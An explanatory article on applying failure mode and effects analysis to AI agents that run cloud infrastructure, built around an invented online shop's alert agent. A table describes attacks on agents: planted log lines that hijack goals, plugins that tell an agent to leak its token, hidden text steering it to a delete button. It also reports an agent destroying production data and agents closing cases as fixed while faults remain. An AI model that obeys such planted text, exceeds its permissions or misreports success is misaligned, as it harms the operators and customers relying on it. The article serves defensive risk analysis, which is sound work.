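# Failure mode analysis for AI agents in cloud infrastructure: finding weaknesses before deployment and monitoring them afterwards

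## What failure mode analysis is, and what AI agents do in the cloud

Failure mode analysis means listing the ways a system could fail before it does, and working out the likely causes, effects and urgency of each. A failure mode is a specific way a component or action can go wrong, such as a valve sticking open or a program deleting the wrong file. The best-known form is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which engineers have applied to weapons, spacecraft and cars for decades.

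AI agents are a recent addition to that list. An AI agent is a language model that chooses a series of actions towards a goal and carries them out using tools. Some companies now let agents work on the computer systems behind their websites. The agents investigate problems, change settings and restart programs, and one wrong command can delete data or stop a service for every customer. In proactive analysis, a team looks for the agent's failure modes before giving it access, and again whenever the agent or its surroundings change. In reactive incident response, a team restores the service after something goes wrong, finds out what happened and adds what it learned to the analysis.

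### The cloud, by way of a shop

In *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing*, Mell and Grance describe the cloud as on-demand network access to a shared pool of servers, storage, networks and applications, which customers can obtain and release quickly and with little effort. A program can create or delete a disk with one request.

Suppose an online shop runs separate services for its catalogue, cart, checkout and payment (the shop and its numbers are invented). Each service runs in containers, which are packages that hold a program and what it needs to run, and a platform called Kubernetes manages the containers. As Kubernetes' *Overview* explains, an operator describes a desired state, such as six copies of checkout, and the platform changes the actual state to match. It replaces containers that fail, adds copies when traffic grows, introduces new versions step by step and can return to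 an old version. It follows foolish instructions in the same way, so if someone asks for zero copies of checkout, Kubernetes is working as designed when it removes all six.

The shop runs its software in two environments: production, which customers use, and staging, a smaller copy where engineers test changes. The two have nearly the same names and settings on purpose, because a test on a very different system would prove little, but the similarity also makes it easy to send a command to the wrong one. Programs use access tokens, strings of characters that work like keys, to show that they are allowed to act. The cloud provider checks whether a token permits a request, but not whether the request is sensible.

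Engineers follow all this through telemetry, the data that a system emits about its behaviour. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer* divides it into metrics (numbers aggregated over time, such as the error rate), logs (timestamped messages) and traces (the path of one request through several services). In the primer's example of what telemetry can miss, a web shop may be up 100% of the time and still be unreliable if a customer who clicks on black shoes sometimes gets something else in the cart.

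### Agents that operate the cloud and agents that run on it

Suppose the shop has two agents. One answers customers' questions about deliveries. It runs in a container like any other program and has no control over the infrastructure. The other responds to alerts. When checkout slows down at three in the morning, the monitoring system starts this agent instead of calling an engineer.

The alert agent handles about thirty alerts a week with seven tools. Three of them read metrics, logs and traces. The other four restart a service, scale it (change the number of copies), roll it back to an earlier version, and edit its configuration. The agent uses one access token for all of this, which the team took from an old maintenance script. The token also permits deleting storage volumes, the virtual disks that hold the shop's orders and their backups. None of the seven tools deletes a volume, but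 the provider checks the token, not the list of tools, so the agent could delete the volumes if it had any way to send its own requests.

*From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey by Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), makes the same distinction between the two kinds of agent. It defines an operational agent as one that pursues an operational goal through repeated observation and tool use, and treats maintaining agents as software products as a separate subject. In practice, the distinction depends more on an agent's permissions than on its assigned job. A coding agent that finds a working cloud token can operate infrastructure whether or not anyone intended it to. This happened at the software company PocketOS, where an agent deleted the company's production data.

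The two agents share many failure modes. Either may lose its connection to the language model, have its token expire, call the wrong tool, misread a reply or follow an instruction that a stranger has planted in its input. When the delivery agent fails, it misinforms one customer at a time, but a failure of the alert agent can stop all customers from checking out. The alert agent also depends on the systems it repairs, so if the shop's internal network fails, the agent may lose its telemetry when it needs it most.

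Few agents in published research have this much power. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 systems built on language models and graded each one's authority by what it did without a new human decision. Fourteen only advised, six investigated but could not change anything, and two could make changes within narrow limits. Neither of those two had evidence from a controlled comparison in production. The count probably understates what is in use, because the survey covers literature up to August 2026 and companies have little reason to publish their own agents' permissions.

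### Fault, error, failure

In everyday speech, "fault", "error" and "failure" often mean the same thing, but using them interchangeably muddles an analysis. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes them. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A failure is the event users notice, in which the delivered service departs from correct service. Failure modes are the forms this departure can take.

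Zhao and colleagues describe an incident that could have happened in the shop. A new release of the payment service keeps data in a cache, a store for quick reuse, that has no size limit. The missing limit is the fault, and it is dormant while the cache is small. Then memory fills up and the program stalls while it tries to free some. That state is the error, and nobody outside can tell as long as payments still go through on time. Avižienis and colleagues note that many errors never cause a failure. Here, the failure comes when payment calls become slow. Checkout repeats the slow calls, which adds traffic and increases the delay until the shop misses its target. The failure mode is "the reply comes too late". "No reply" and "the wrong amount charged" would be other failure modes of the same service, with different causes and remedies.

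Now suppose the alert agent handles this case. It restarts the payment service, which empties the memory. The delay drops, the alert clears and the agent reports success, but the fault remains and the memory starts to fill again. Rolling back the release would have removed the cause. Even then, as Zhao and colleagues point out, recovery is complete only once the service target and the queues behind the service have returned to an acceptable state. Restarting the service and closing the case is therefore a failure mode of the agent itself. It is a silent failure, in which every step reports success although the result is wrong.

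Definitions of "error" and "fault" vary, so readers who consult other documents should check them first. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) follows an international software vocabulary, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, in which an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software. The error therefore comes before the fault, which reverses the order used by Avižienis and colleagues. Their order fits the other terms used here better.

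### From hardware to online services

IBM's *What is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA)?* traces the method to the US military of the 1940s. By August 1966 NASA had a written version for the Apollo program, *Procedure for Failure Mode, Effects, and Criticality Analysis (FMECA)* (1966), meant to find the hardware items that contributed most to unreliability and to danger for the crew. "Criticality" refers to an added step in which analysts rank each failure mode by severity and probability together. The method became routine in defence purchasing through the US Department of Defense's *Procedures for Performing a Failure Mode, Effects and Criticality Analysis* (1980). The department complained in the foreword that engineers had made limited use of such analyses to improve designs, chiefly because the analyses came too late and in isolation from the design work. The same complaint applies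 to a team that analyses its agent after giving it the token. The standard also excluded software. IBM now lists a software variant of FMEA, but an analyst who applies an old worksheet to an AI agent is using it outside its original scope.

Site reliability engineering (SRE), the practice of having software engineers design and automate the running of large online services, added measurement and a tolerance for small failures. Google's *Introduction* to its book on the subject dates the company's practice to 2003. A team sets a service level objective (SLO), a target for a measured quality of service over a stated period, and the error budget is the amount of failure that target allows. With a target of 99.99% availability, the budget is 0.01%, or a little over four minutes in thirty days, and the team may use it to take risks on new releases. After a significant incident, the team writes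 a postmortem that looks for causes without assigning blame. Google also reports that roughly 70% of outages come from changes to a live system, and every remedy available to the alert agent is such a change.

Google engineers have since described the limits of this approach in an article from USENIX, the computing systems association. Error budgets suited web services that kept little data of their own. For lost data or breaches of privacy, the engineers write, the acceptable budget is zero, and postmortems are a poor guide to something that has never happened. In the shop, an error budget can allow a few minutes of slow checkout but not the loss of the order records, and the team cannot wait for such a loss in order to learn from it.

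### Why an agent is harder to analyse than a script

An analyst can read a script line by line and work out what happens if each command fails or runs at the wrong moment. Given the same inputs, a script will normally take the same path each time, but an agent may not. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six language models 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, and ran each task ten times per model. The simulated tools always returned the same answer to the same call, so any variation came from the models.

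Yagubyan compared the runs in pairs. To score the order of tools, he counted the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided the count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from one. If one run reads metrics, reads logs and restarts, and another skips the logs, the score is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.67. The average over all tasks and models was 0.87. To score the arguments, which are the details filled into each call, he divided the number of details two calls shared by the number of distinct details in both. The average was 0.69. The final texts matched word for word in fewer than 5% of cases.

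The variation in arguments did no measurable harm in these tasks; runs with different search phrases or date formats succeeded about as often. This is much less reassuring for cloud work than for calendar tasks, because a single changed argument can direct a command at the wrong environment. For example, two scaling commands might have the same service, region and number of copies, but one names staging and the other production. They share three of five distinct details and so score 0.6, not far below Yagubyan's average. The study also has a single author and tested models from 2024 and 2025 with the usual random sampling switched on, so its exact figures may not carry over to current agents.

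Switching off the randomness would only partly help. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) explains that even when the model always picks its most likely next word, a small difference in a tool's reply can lead two runs to take different steps, and rounding and hardware can introduce differences when the replies are identical. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) argues that more capable models are not automatically more reliable. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that on Toolathlon, a benchmark of tool-use tasks, 22.5% of model-task pairs succeeded in some runs and failed in others. One successful test is therefore weak evidence that an agent is reliable. If the alert agent chose a harmful remedy in one run out of twenty, there would still be about a 60% chance of seeing no harmful choice in ten runs.

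The agent also picks its own steps. With seven tools and six steps, there are 117,649 possible sequences of tool calls, even ignoring their arguments, which is too many for a team to review one by one. Most of these sequences are pointless and the agent will never produce them. But nobody can say in advance which ones it will produce, so the analysis has to start from what the tools and the token make possible.

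Text written by strangers can influence an agent's choices. Logs contain text that customers typed, for instance in the field for delivery notes, and the language model reads it together with its instructions. An attacker can use the field for prompt injection by writing text that looks like an instruction to the agent. A script that searches the same logs for an error code isn't affected by the rest of the message. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) lists untrusted text in logs among the ways cloud agents go wrong, along with outdated metrics and confusing production with staging.

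Finally, an agent can do damage even when every component works. In a hypothetical example from He and Yu, an agent has to free disk space and finds a backup volume that is 95% full. The volume has a directory called "active", which holds the restore points that production relies on. The agent takes the name to mean backups still in preparation and deletes the contents. The command is well-formed, the agent has permission to run it, and the storage system executes it correctly.

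Ordinary automation can fail in nearly the same way. Google's engineers describe a program that lowers a service's quota of computing resources when the service seems to use less than its share. In 2021 the program received a usage figure that was far too low for a critical service and, as designed, calculated a new quota from it. A safety delay held the change back for several weeks so that someone could step in, but nobody was told about it, and it caused a significant outage when it took effect. The error was upstream, in the usage figure. An inspection of the program that cut the quota would have found no defect, and the same would be true of the tools in He and Yu's case.

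## Listing what the agent can do and how it is known to fail

A team first lists its agent's tools and permissions, because it cannot judge how the agent might fail without knowing what the agent can reach. It then goes through published catalogues of agent failures and keeps the ones that those tools and permissions make possible.

### An inventory of tools and permissions

Zhao and colleagues want every tool to declare its inputs, time limit, cost and side effects, and the identity it runs under. They also want it to declare whether an action is reversible, what should be true afterwards, and the blast radius, which is how much of a system one action can damage. For a failure analysis, the team also has to check the token's permissions with the cloud provider, because a tool's documentation covers only the intended use. The team should also record what text the agent reads before it acts,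 since that text can contain outdated or planted information.

Five rows of the shop's inventory might look like this (all details are invented). The runbook in the last column is a page of instructions for a known problem. The program that starts the agent puts the matching runbook into the prompt along with the alert.

| Tool | Access needed, and access granted | Can someone undo it? | Blast radius | Side effects | Text the agent reads first |
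|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Needs to read production logs; the token also permits changes and deletions | Nothing to undo | None directly, but a misreading affects every later step | Large searches cost money and slow the log system | Error messages, customers' delivery notes |
| Restart a service | Needs four services in production; the token covers every service in production and staging | Partly: the service returns, but requests in progress fail | One service and those that call it | Erases evidence of the fault from memory | Alert, runbook, metrics |
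| Scale a service | Needs a range of 3 to 12 copies; the token sets no minimum | Yes, within minutes | One service; zero copies of checkout stops all sales | Extra copies open extra database connections | Metrics, which may be minutes old |
| Roll back a release | Needs the last few versions; the token permits any stored version | Only if the old version can read the current data | One service and all its users | Removes other fixes from the same release | Developers' release notes |
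| Edit configuration | Needs a handful of settings; the token permits all of them | Yes, if someone kept the old value | The whole shop, where services share a setting | Restarts every service that uses the setting | Runbook, comments in the existing configuration |

All five rows list the same identity, the old maintenance script's account. If a service is deleted, the provider's audit log will show only that account, and nobody will know whether the agent or the script deleted it. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025) recommends a unique identity for each agent, so that a team can give it narrow permissions and trace its actions.

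The inventory also needs a row for deleting the storage volumes, which can't be undone. The token permits deletion, although no tool does it directly. The agent may still be able to delete a volume through the configuration tool. In Kubernetes, a container's settings include the command it runs at startup and the account it runs under, so if the tool accepts any setting, the agent could start a container that deletes a volume. The team would probably not have found this by reading the names of the seven tools.

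Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) extends the inventory to components that the agent uses. It recommends listing every plugin, prompt template and tool description alongside the ordinary code, with fixed versions. A tool description is the text that describes a tool's function to the language model, so rewording "restart a service" as "fix a slow service" may change how often the agent restarts things without changing the program's code.

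### Four levels of authority

The risk of a tool also depends on who decides to use it. For agents, the authority levels that Zhao and colleagues used in their audit run from L1 to L4:

- **L1, advises.** The agent retrieves information and recommends, while a person chooses the evidence and carries out every action.
- **L2, investigates read-only.** The agent chooses its own queries but changes nothing. It needs a query budget and a rule for when to stop.
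- **L3, acts under supervision.** The agent prepares or executes a specific action that a person has approved, with a preview and a way back.
- **L4, acts alone within limits.** The agent detects, investigates and executes reversible actions that people approved in advance. People set the policy, review exceptions and keep a switch that stops the agent.

None of the audited systems worked at L3, and two, Nissist and STRATUS, worked at L4. Nissist executes supported steps from troubleshooting guides and hands everything else to an engineer. STRATUS can undo its own changes. The evidence for Nissist comes from a study with 20 on-call engineers and five incidents, while the evidence for STRATUS comes from benchmarks.

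The shop's agent doesn't fit any of the four levels. It acts alone, as at L4, but L4 covers only reversible actions within limits, and the inventory shows that a restart or a rollback may not be fully reversible. The team could grade each tool separately, for example with log searches at L2, configuration edits at L3 and scaling between 3 and 12 copies at L4. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' expectation that higher authority will consist of many narrow permissions rather than a single general one.

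These grades describe what a system did when researchers evaluated it, but a failure analysis also has to cover what the system could do. If the team tells the agent only to investigate but doesn't change the token, the agent is at L2 only while it follows that instruction.

### Failures that attackers cause

Bryan and colleagues belong to Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses. They describe their work on the 2025 taxonomy as a failure mode and effects analysis of current and expected agents. To build it, they interviewed outside developers, tried to make existing systems fail, reviewed code and consulted other teams in the company. They list 27 failure modes, separating those that are new with agents from those known in other AI systems, and security failures (loss of the system's confidentiality, availability or integrity) from safety failures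 (harm to users or society).

For each mode, the paper gives the effects, the part of a system where it is likely to occur and sample scenarios, much like the columns of an FMEA worksheet. An ordinary worksheet starts from the parts of one system, but this list has to cover agents as different as email assistants and drone swarms. The authors warn that not every mode applies to every agent and that the list isn't exhaustive. The shop can drop "parasocial relationships", because people don't grow attached to a program that answers alerts. It should keep misinterpretation of instructions, excessive agency, insufficient isolation and incorrect permissions. Its token is a clear example of incorrect permissions.

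In June 2026 Microsoft added seven failure modes after a year of test attacks on deployed agents. By then many agents used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. Researchers published 99 vulnerabilities in MCP-related software in 2025. The descriptions below follow Microsoft's, but the cloud examples are invented.

| Addition | How it works | Example in a cloud |
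|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A third-party component carries written instructions that change the agent's behaviour without changing any program code | A downloaded log-search plugin tells the agent to put its access token into every query |
| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's final goal | A planted log line recommends switching off the check that raised the alert, and the agent now works to silence alerts |
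| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent claims an identity or permissions it lacks, and the coordinating agent doesn't check | The delivery agent claims to speak for the on-call engineer and asks for a restart of payment |
| Visual attack on a computer-use agent | An agent that works through a screen obeys text that people can't see | Tiny text in a dashboard image directs the agent to the "delete" button |
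| Session context contamination | Data from early in a session biases later steps, though no single step looks wrong | A log entry calls the payment database a test copy, and twenty steps later the agent treats it as one |
| MCP or plugin abuse | A malicious tool server uses the protocol to override trusted tools | A charting tool's description tells the agent to send all restart commands through it |
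| Capability disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, its instructions or what triggers human approval | The agent copies its tool list into a support ticket, and an attacker learns which commands need no approval |

All seven additions describe an attack or something that makes one easier, as one would expect from a red team, so they are a poor guide to accidents. The alert agent uses no screen, takes no requests from other agents and has only tools that the shop's team wrote, so four of the seven don't apply to it yet. Goal hijacking, contamination and disclosure do apply, because the agent reads text that customers typed. Contamination can also happen without an attacker, since an outdated log entry could mislead the agent in the same way.

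The post gives frequencies only in words such as "high frequency", so readers can't tell how many of the tested agents each attack worked on. It lists bypassing human approval as the most consistently exploited weakness, which matters most when a team decides whether to release an agent.

### Failures of diagnosis

The alert agent mostly diagnoses faults, and a wrong diagnosis can lead to a harmful repair even without outside interference. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) catalogues how language models go wrong when they reason from alerts to the cause of a cloud failure. The study tested six open models in 48,000 runs, using 152 recorded faults from a small demo system and 148 from Online Boutique, a demonstration web shop with 60 components. The models received a list of alerts and had to propose three possible causes, giving the faulty component, the type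 of fault and how the trouble spread for each. They received all the information at once in one set-up, while in two others they worked as agents and used tools to look up the connections between components.

To build the catalogue, the researchers read 30 outputs and noted recurring mistakes. They then refined the definitions over seven rounds, in each of which a person and a language model labelled 20 new outputs in parallel. The final catalogue lists 16 reasoning failures. GPT-5 then labelled 3,073 runs. Two of the researchers checked 30 of these and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect.

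On the small system, the best result had the right component and fault type among the three guesses in 36% of cases, compared with 6% for random guessing. On Online Boutique, the best result was 9%, compared with 0.4% by chance. A run contained about five reasoning failures on average, so finding one is only weak evidence that the answer is wrong.

To find out which failures matter, Riddell and colleagues compared p₁, the share of correct answers when a failure is present, with p₀, the share when it is absent. The risk difference is p₁ − p₀ and the relative risk is p₁/p₀. If 40% of runs without a failure were correct and 20% of runs with it (invented figures), the risk difference would be −0.20 and the relative risk 0.5. Four failures had a risk difference below −0.15 and a relative risk below 0.55. In the shop they might look like this:

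- **Anchoring.** The agent blames the latest release at once and investigates nothing else.
- **Stalled progress.** It runs the same log search again and again.
- **Arbitrary evidence selection.** It studies whichever alerts it happens to pick, with no rule for which to check first.
- **Failure to update.** It still blames the release after the metrics show that the slowdown began an hour earlier.

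These are associations, and a difficult fault could cause both stalled reasoning and a wrong answer. Unexpectedly, "confused provenance", blaming the component that reports a symptom instead of its source, was associated with more correct answers. The researchers attribute this to the demand for three guesses, because an agent can argue its third guess badly and still get the first one right. The failure is still worth listing for the shop, because checkout will report most of the errors that payment causes.

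The accuracy figures probably understate what current models can do. All six models date from 2024 or 2025, none is proprietary, and each case had a single fault. The types of mistake seem more likely to carry over than the percentages.

Zhao and colleagues add two diagnostic failures specific to operations. The first is context overload, in which the agent has so much material that it overlooks a rare but decisive piece of evidence. Riddell and colleagues saw something similar. When they withheld the alerts derived from traces, the models' answers usually improved. The models had concentrated on these numerous, noisy alerts at the expense of less frequent signals. The second failure is stale knowledge, in which the agent relies on a command, resource or dependency that no longer exists. For example, the shop's runbook for slow payments might name a database that the team replaced last year.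 Riddell and colleagues' experiment couldn't have revealed this failure, because their models had no runbooks.

### Failures of cooperation and checking

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues (2025), is based on records of agents working in teams. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the researchers used grounded theory, deriving the categories from the records instead of starting with a list. That paper reports more than 200 records from seven software frameworks. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports 1,642 records, also from seven frameworks, labeled by a language model. The smaller set may be the one people read to build the categories.

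The taxonomy has 14 modes in three groups, with shares of all failures as *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* reports them:

- **System design (42%).** Agents disobey the task, disobey their role, repeat steps, lose the conversation history or don't recognise when to stop.
- **Misalignment between agents (37%).** Agents restart the conversation, fail to ask when something is unclear, drift off the task, withhold information, ignore another agent's input or act against their own stated reasoning.
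- **Verification (21%).** Agents stop too early, check too little or check wrongly.

Most of the MAST failure modes can apply to the alert agent even though it works alone, because only a few, such as withholding information or ignoring another agent, need a second agent. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to the runs of an agent that investigates problems. Withholding information made up 0.8% of the failures and ignoring another agent's input 1.9%, compared with 11.8% for disobeying the task and 9.1% for incorrect verification.

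Incorrect verification, in which an agent approves a wrong result, was also the failure that best separated failed runs from successful ones. With the model Gemini-3-Flash, it occurred in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it occurred in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. For the shop, the question of what the agent checks before it closes a case therefore moves near the top of the list. If it checks only the alert, it will accept a restart as a fix while the fault remains.

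The percentages in all these studies deserve some caution. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that several language models assigning causes to the same failures disagreed on the finer categories, even with identical inputs and definitions. It also notes that faulty runs often finish without any error message, so logs alone aren't enough to label the failures. A team can use MAST as a list of failures to look for without relying on the frequencies.

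*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST is based on agents that share a coordinator and a workspace. MAST therefore also misses some of the ways that agents with private information can fail. If the shop's agent began to consult the payment provider's agent, for instance, one might never discover that the other has a tool that would solve the problem.

### Failures in making changes

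These catalogues contain little about the commands that change a cloud system. Riddell and colleagues' models could only read, MAST describes how agents work together, and Microsoft concentrates on how an attacker gets control. Zhao and colleagues come closest, with a table of eight failure modes drawn from their survey of published systems. The table lists a signal and a safeguard for each mode. One mode is the "unsafe write", in which scaling, rerouting traffic or rolling back makes the incident worse. Its signal is a failed check before the change, or worse service after a trial on a small part of production.

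That single row covers every change the alert agent can make, so the shop has to split it by tool. Scaling fails when the agent sets the number to zero or picks the wrong environment. A rollback fails when the old version can't read data that the new version has written. These failure modes have to come from the inventory because they depend on how the shop stores its orders, which no general catalogue could cover.

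In the survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Syed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) describe a cloud misconfiguration that leads to data loss, a loop that makes 10,000 unintended requests, and an agent that deletes files still in use because they match the word "old". The last example resembles the failure of He and Yu's agent, which misread the name of a backup directory. Syed and colleagues also rate the severity of each example, but they call the ratings illustrative, so a team has to score its own failure modes. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* cites a collection of 63 documented production incidents, which includes real cases of runaway loops, exhausted budgets and endless retries.

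Zhao and colleagues also list automation bias, in which a person accepts a fluent but uncertain diagnosis. A very short review time is one sign of it. This failure requires a human decision, so it affects L1 to L3 and mostly disappears at L4. If the shop moves configuration edits from L4 to L3, it lowers the risk that the agent makes an unsafe write but adds the risk that a tired engineer approves one. The change may well be worthwhile, but automation bias then belongs on the list.

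### A checklist for the shop agent

To merge the catalogues, the team drops failure modes its agent can't have, combines duplicates, and rewrites each remaining mode as something that could happen with a particular tool or input.

| What could go wrong | Tool or input | Where the candidate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts on an instruction or false statement planted in a log | Logs, then any change | Bryan and colleagues; Microsoft |
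| It settles on one cause and ignores later evidence | Metrics, logs, traces | Riddell and colleagues |
| It blames the service that reports the symptom | Metrics, logs, traces | Riddell and colleagues |
| It overlooks the decisive line among thousands | Logs | Zhao and colleagues |
| It follows an outdated runbook | Runbook | Zhao and colleagues |
| It repeats searches or restarts without progress | Logs, restart | MAST; Riddell and colleagues |
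| It closes the case when the alert clears, although the fault remains | Restart | MAST; *Think Locally, Explain Globally* |
| It sends a valid command to the wrong environment, or scales a service to zero | Scale and all other changes | Inventory; He and Yu |
| It rolls back to a version that can't read the current data | Roll back | Inventory |
| It changes a shared setting and disturbs healthy services | Edit configuration | Inventory |
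| It deletes a volume, or does anything else that the token permits | No tool | Inventory; Bryan and colleagues |
| An engineer approves a plausible but wrong proposal | Any action at L3 | Zhao and colleagues |

The team can discuss twelve rows in one meeting, but some rows are less precise than others. "Anything else that the token permits" covers many commands that nobody has listed, and the team can make it cover far fewer by giving the agent its own token. The team should revisit the table whenever a tool, a permission or a runbook changes, even if the language model stays the same. Zhao and colleagues observe that permissions and tool definitions change faster than prompts do.

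## Ranking failure modes and tracing how they combine

The shop's checklist has twelve unranked rows, and the team can't deal with all of them before the agent starts work. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) distinguish a failure mode from a risk, which also accounts for the failure's likelihood and severity. FMEA turns failure modes into risks by scoring them on a worksheet. The worksheet treats each failure separately, so the team also needs fault trees for incidents that happen only when several failures combine.

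### The worksheet, column by column

A team fills in the worksheet from left to right. It starts with the function, which is what the agent should achieve with a tool, because this determines what counts as a failure. The failure mode is one way the agent could fail to achieve it, and the cause is why that could happen. A failure mode with two likely causes gets two rows, since each cause has its own frequency and remedy. The effect is the harm to customers or the business. Under "existing control" the team lists only what is in place today. It then scores severity (S), occurrence (O) and detection (D), and adds an action and an owner responsible for carrying it out.

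Here are three rows for the shop's agent, shown as columns to fit the page. All entries and scores are invented, and job titles stand in for people's names.

| Column | Deletion | Scaling down | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Change a service's settings | Match the number of copies to the traffic | Revive a service that has stopped responding |
| Failure mode | Starts a container that deletes a production volume | Cuts checkout from ten copies to three during a sale | Restarts a healthy service |
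| Cause | The agent tries to clear a full disk, and its token permits deletion | The metrics are twenty minutes old and show little traffic | The agent blames the service that reports the symptom |
| Effect | The shop loses its orders and their backups for good | Many customers can't pay until someone adds copies | Requests in progress fail, and evidence of the real fault disappears |
| Existing control | None | An alert for slow checkout | A message in the team's chat after each restart |
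| Severity | 10 | 7 | 4 |
| Occurrence | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Detection | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| S × O × D | 180 | 210 | 84 |
| Action | Give the agent its own token, with no right to delete volumes | Reject scaling requests that rely on metrics older than two minutes | Require a failed health check before a restart |
| Owner | Platform engineer | Monitoring engineer | The agent's developer |

Each score runs from 1 to 10. On the scales in *Online exams and the COVID-19 pandemic*, which applies FMEA to the fairness of examinations, a severity of 4 is minor, 7 is major and 10 is hazardous. An occurrence of 2 is remote and 7 is moderately high. A higher detection score means the failure is harder to detect, and at 10 detection is almost impossible.

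For an agent with access to production, detection has to mean catching the failure before it does harm. The provider's audit log would record the deletion within seconds, but the orders would already be gone, so the row gets a 9 for detection.

The risk priority number (RPN) is the product of the three scores, S × O × D, and lies between 1 and 1,000. Scaling ranks first with an RPN of 210, deletion second with 180 and restarts third with 84. A team that works down this list will address the failure that temporarily stops some customers from paying before the one that destroys the order records.

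### Why the product misleads

The scores are ordinal, so they rank failures, but the gaps between scores have no fixed size. A severity of 10 is worse than a 5, but not necessarily twice as bad. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, a study of two English hospitals, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) call multiplying the scores invalid for this reason.

Relabeling one step of the shop's severity scale can change the ranking. If the top level were labeled 12 instead of 10, the levels would keep their order and the team would know nothing new about any failure, but deletion would score 12 × 2 × 9 = 216 and overtake scaling. With the original label, deletion would also move to the top if someone raised its occurrence from 2 to 3, because it would score 10 × 3 × 9 = 270. Nobody on the team has the evidence to tell a 2 from a 3.

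Shebl and colleagues list further oddities, drawing on earlier engineering work. The RPN can take only 120 different values, which leaves 88% of the range empty. The highest value is 1,000 and the next is 900. An RPN of 60 can come from 24 different combinations of scores, with very different consequences. A failure with a severity of 3 and two other scores of 8 has an RPN of 192, as does one with a severity of 8 and other scores of 3 and 8, but one more point of severity adds 64 to the first and only 24 to the second.

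That last example explains the shop's result. An extra point of severity adds O × D to the RPN, which is 18 for the deletion and 30 for scaling. The rarer a failure is, the less its severity counts, which is a flaw when the shop couldn't survive even one occurrence.

Multiplying loss by frequency makes sense when both are real quantities. If a needless restart loses 40 orders and happens twelve times a year, it loses 480 orders a year, and the team can compare that with the number lost to bad scaling. A yearly figure like this would not make sense for a failure that loses every order the shop has ever taken.

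### Putting severity first

The car industry, one of the heaviest users of FMEA, has moved away from the RPN. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, compares a failure scored 10, 8, 3 for severity, occurrence and detection with one scored 3, 8, 10. Both have an RPN of 240, but the first can kill a customer and the second causes at most a minor annoyance. The older rules handled such cases by requiring attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN. AIAG (2008), the American car industry's standards group, already suggested in its manual that teams shouldn't use the RPN as their primary measure of risk.

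In 2019 AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with action priority (AIAG, *(FMEA) Failure Mode & Effects Analysis*; VDA QMC, 2023). SAE International (2021), an engineers' association, then added the method to its own FMEA standard. The team looks up its three scores in a table, instead of multiplying them, to get a priority of high, medium or low. According to Relyence's *FMEA AP (Action Priority)*, a software vendor's help page, the table gives most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detection. If the priority is high, the team must either recommend better prevention or detection, or document why the current controls are acceptable.

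The handbook's tables are for cars and the factories that make them, so the shop might write a similar but simpler rule. A failure with a severity of 9 or 10 blocks the agent's release until someone has completed the action or signed a written reason for skipping it. The team sorts all other rows by severity, then occurrence, then detection. Deletion now comes first, scaling second and restarts third. A frequent nuisance can still stay at the bottom of the list for years while its costs add up, so it is useful to check the yearly cost in lost orders too.

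Severity can also determine who has to respond. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) adapts FMEA to sort the findings of programs that monitor an agent. It replaces detection with exposure, which is how many components a failure affects and for how long. It takes its four severity levels from an American military safety standard. A catastrophic failure stops automated processing, and a critical one needs human review before anyone relies on the result. Staff check a sample of marginal failures, and software handles negligible ones.

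One experiment applied this to 220 runs of an agent that checks invented accounting documents. The rules sent 243 critical findings to people and left 10,210 marginal ones to automatic tracking. This gave people much less to read, but the monitors couldn't distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, so the experiment doesn't show that the right cases reached a person.

### Scoring the deletion again

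Once the team has chosen its actions, it scores the row again. Suppose it takes three steps against the deletion:

- It gives the agent a separate token that can't delete volumes. Occurrence falls from 2 to 1.
- It switches on a seven-day hold, during which the provider keeps each deleted volume and alerts the on-call engineer. Detection falls from 9 to 2.
- It copies the backups to a second cloud account that the agent can't reach. At worst the shop would close for some hours and lose the orders since the last copy, so severity falls from 10 to 7.

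The new RPN is 7 × 1 × 2 = 14. With the new token alone, it would have been 10 × 1 × 9 = 90, and the row would still fall under the rule for severities of 9 and 10, because the loss would be just as bad if it happened. The alert matters as much as the hold because a delay can pass unnoticed, as a safety delay did for several weeks in the outage that Google's engineers described.

The drop from 180 to 14 doesn't mean that the risk has fallen by 92%, for the same reason that the original product meant little. The new scores are only predictions until someone checks them by trying to delete a test volume with the agent's token and restoring the orders from the copy. VDA QMC includes assigning responsibilities, setting deadlines and confirming that an action works in the same step.

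### Where occurrence scores come from

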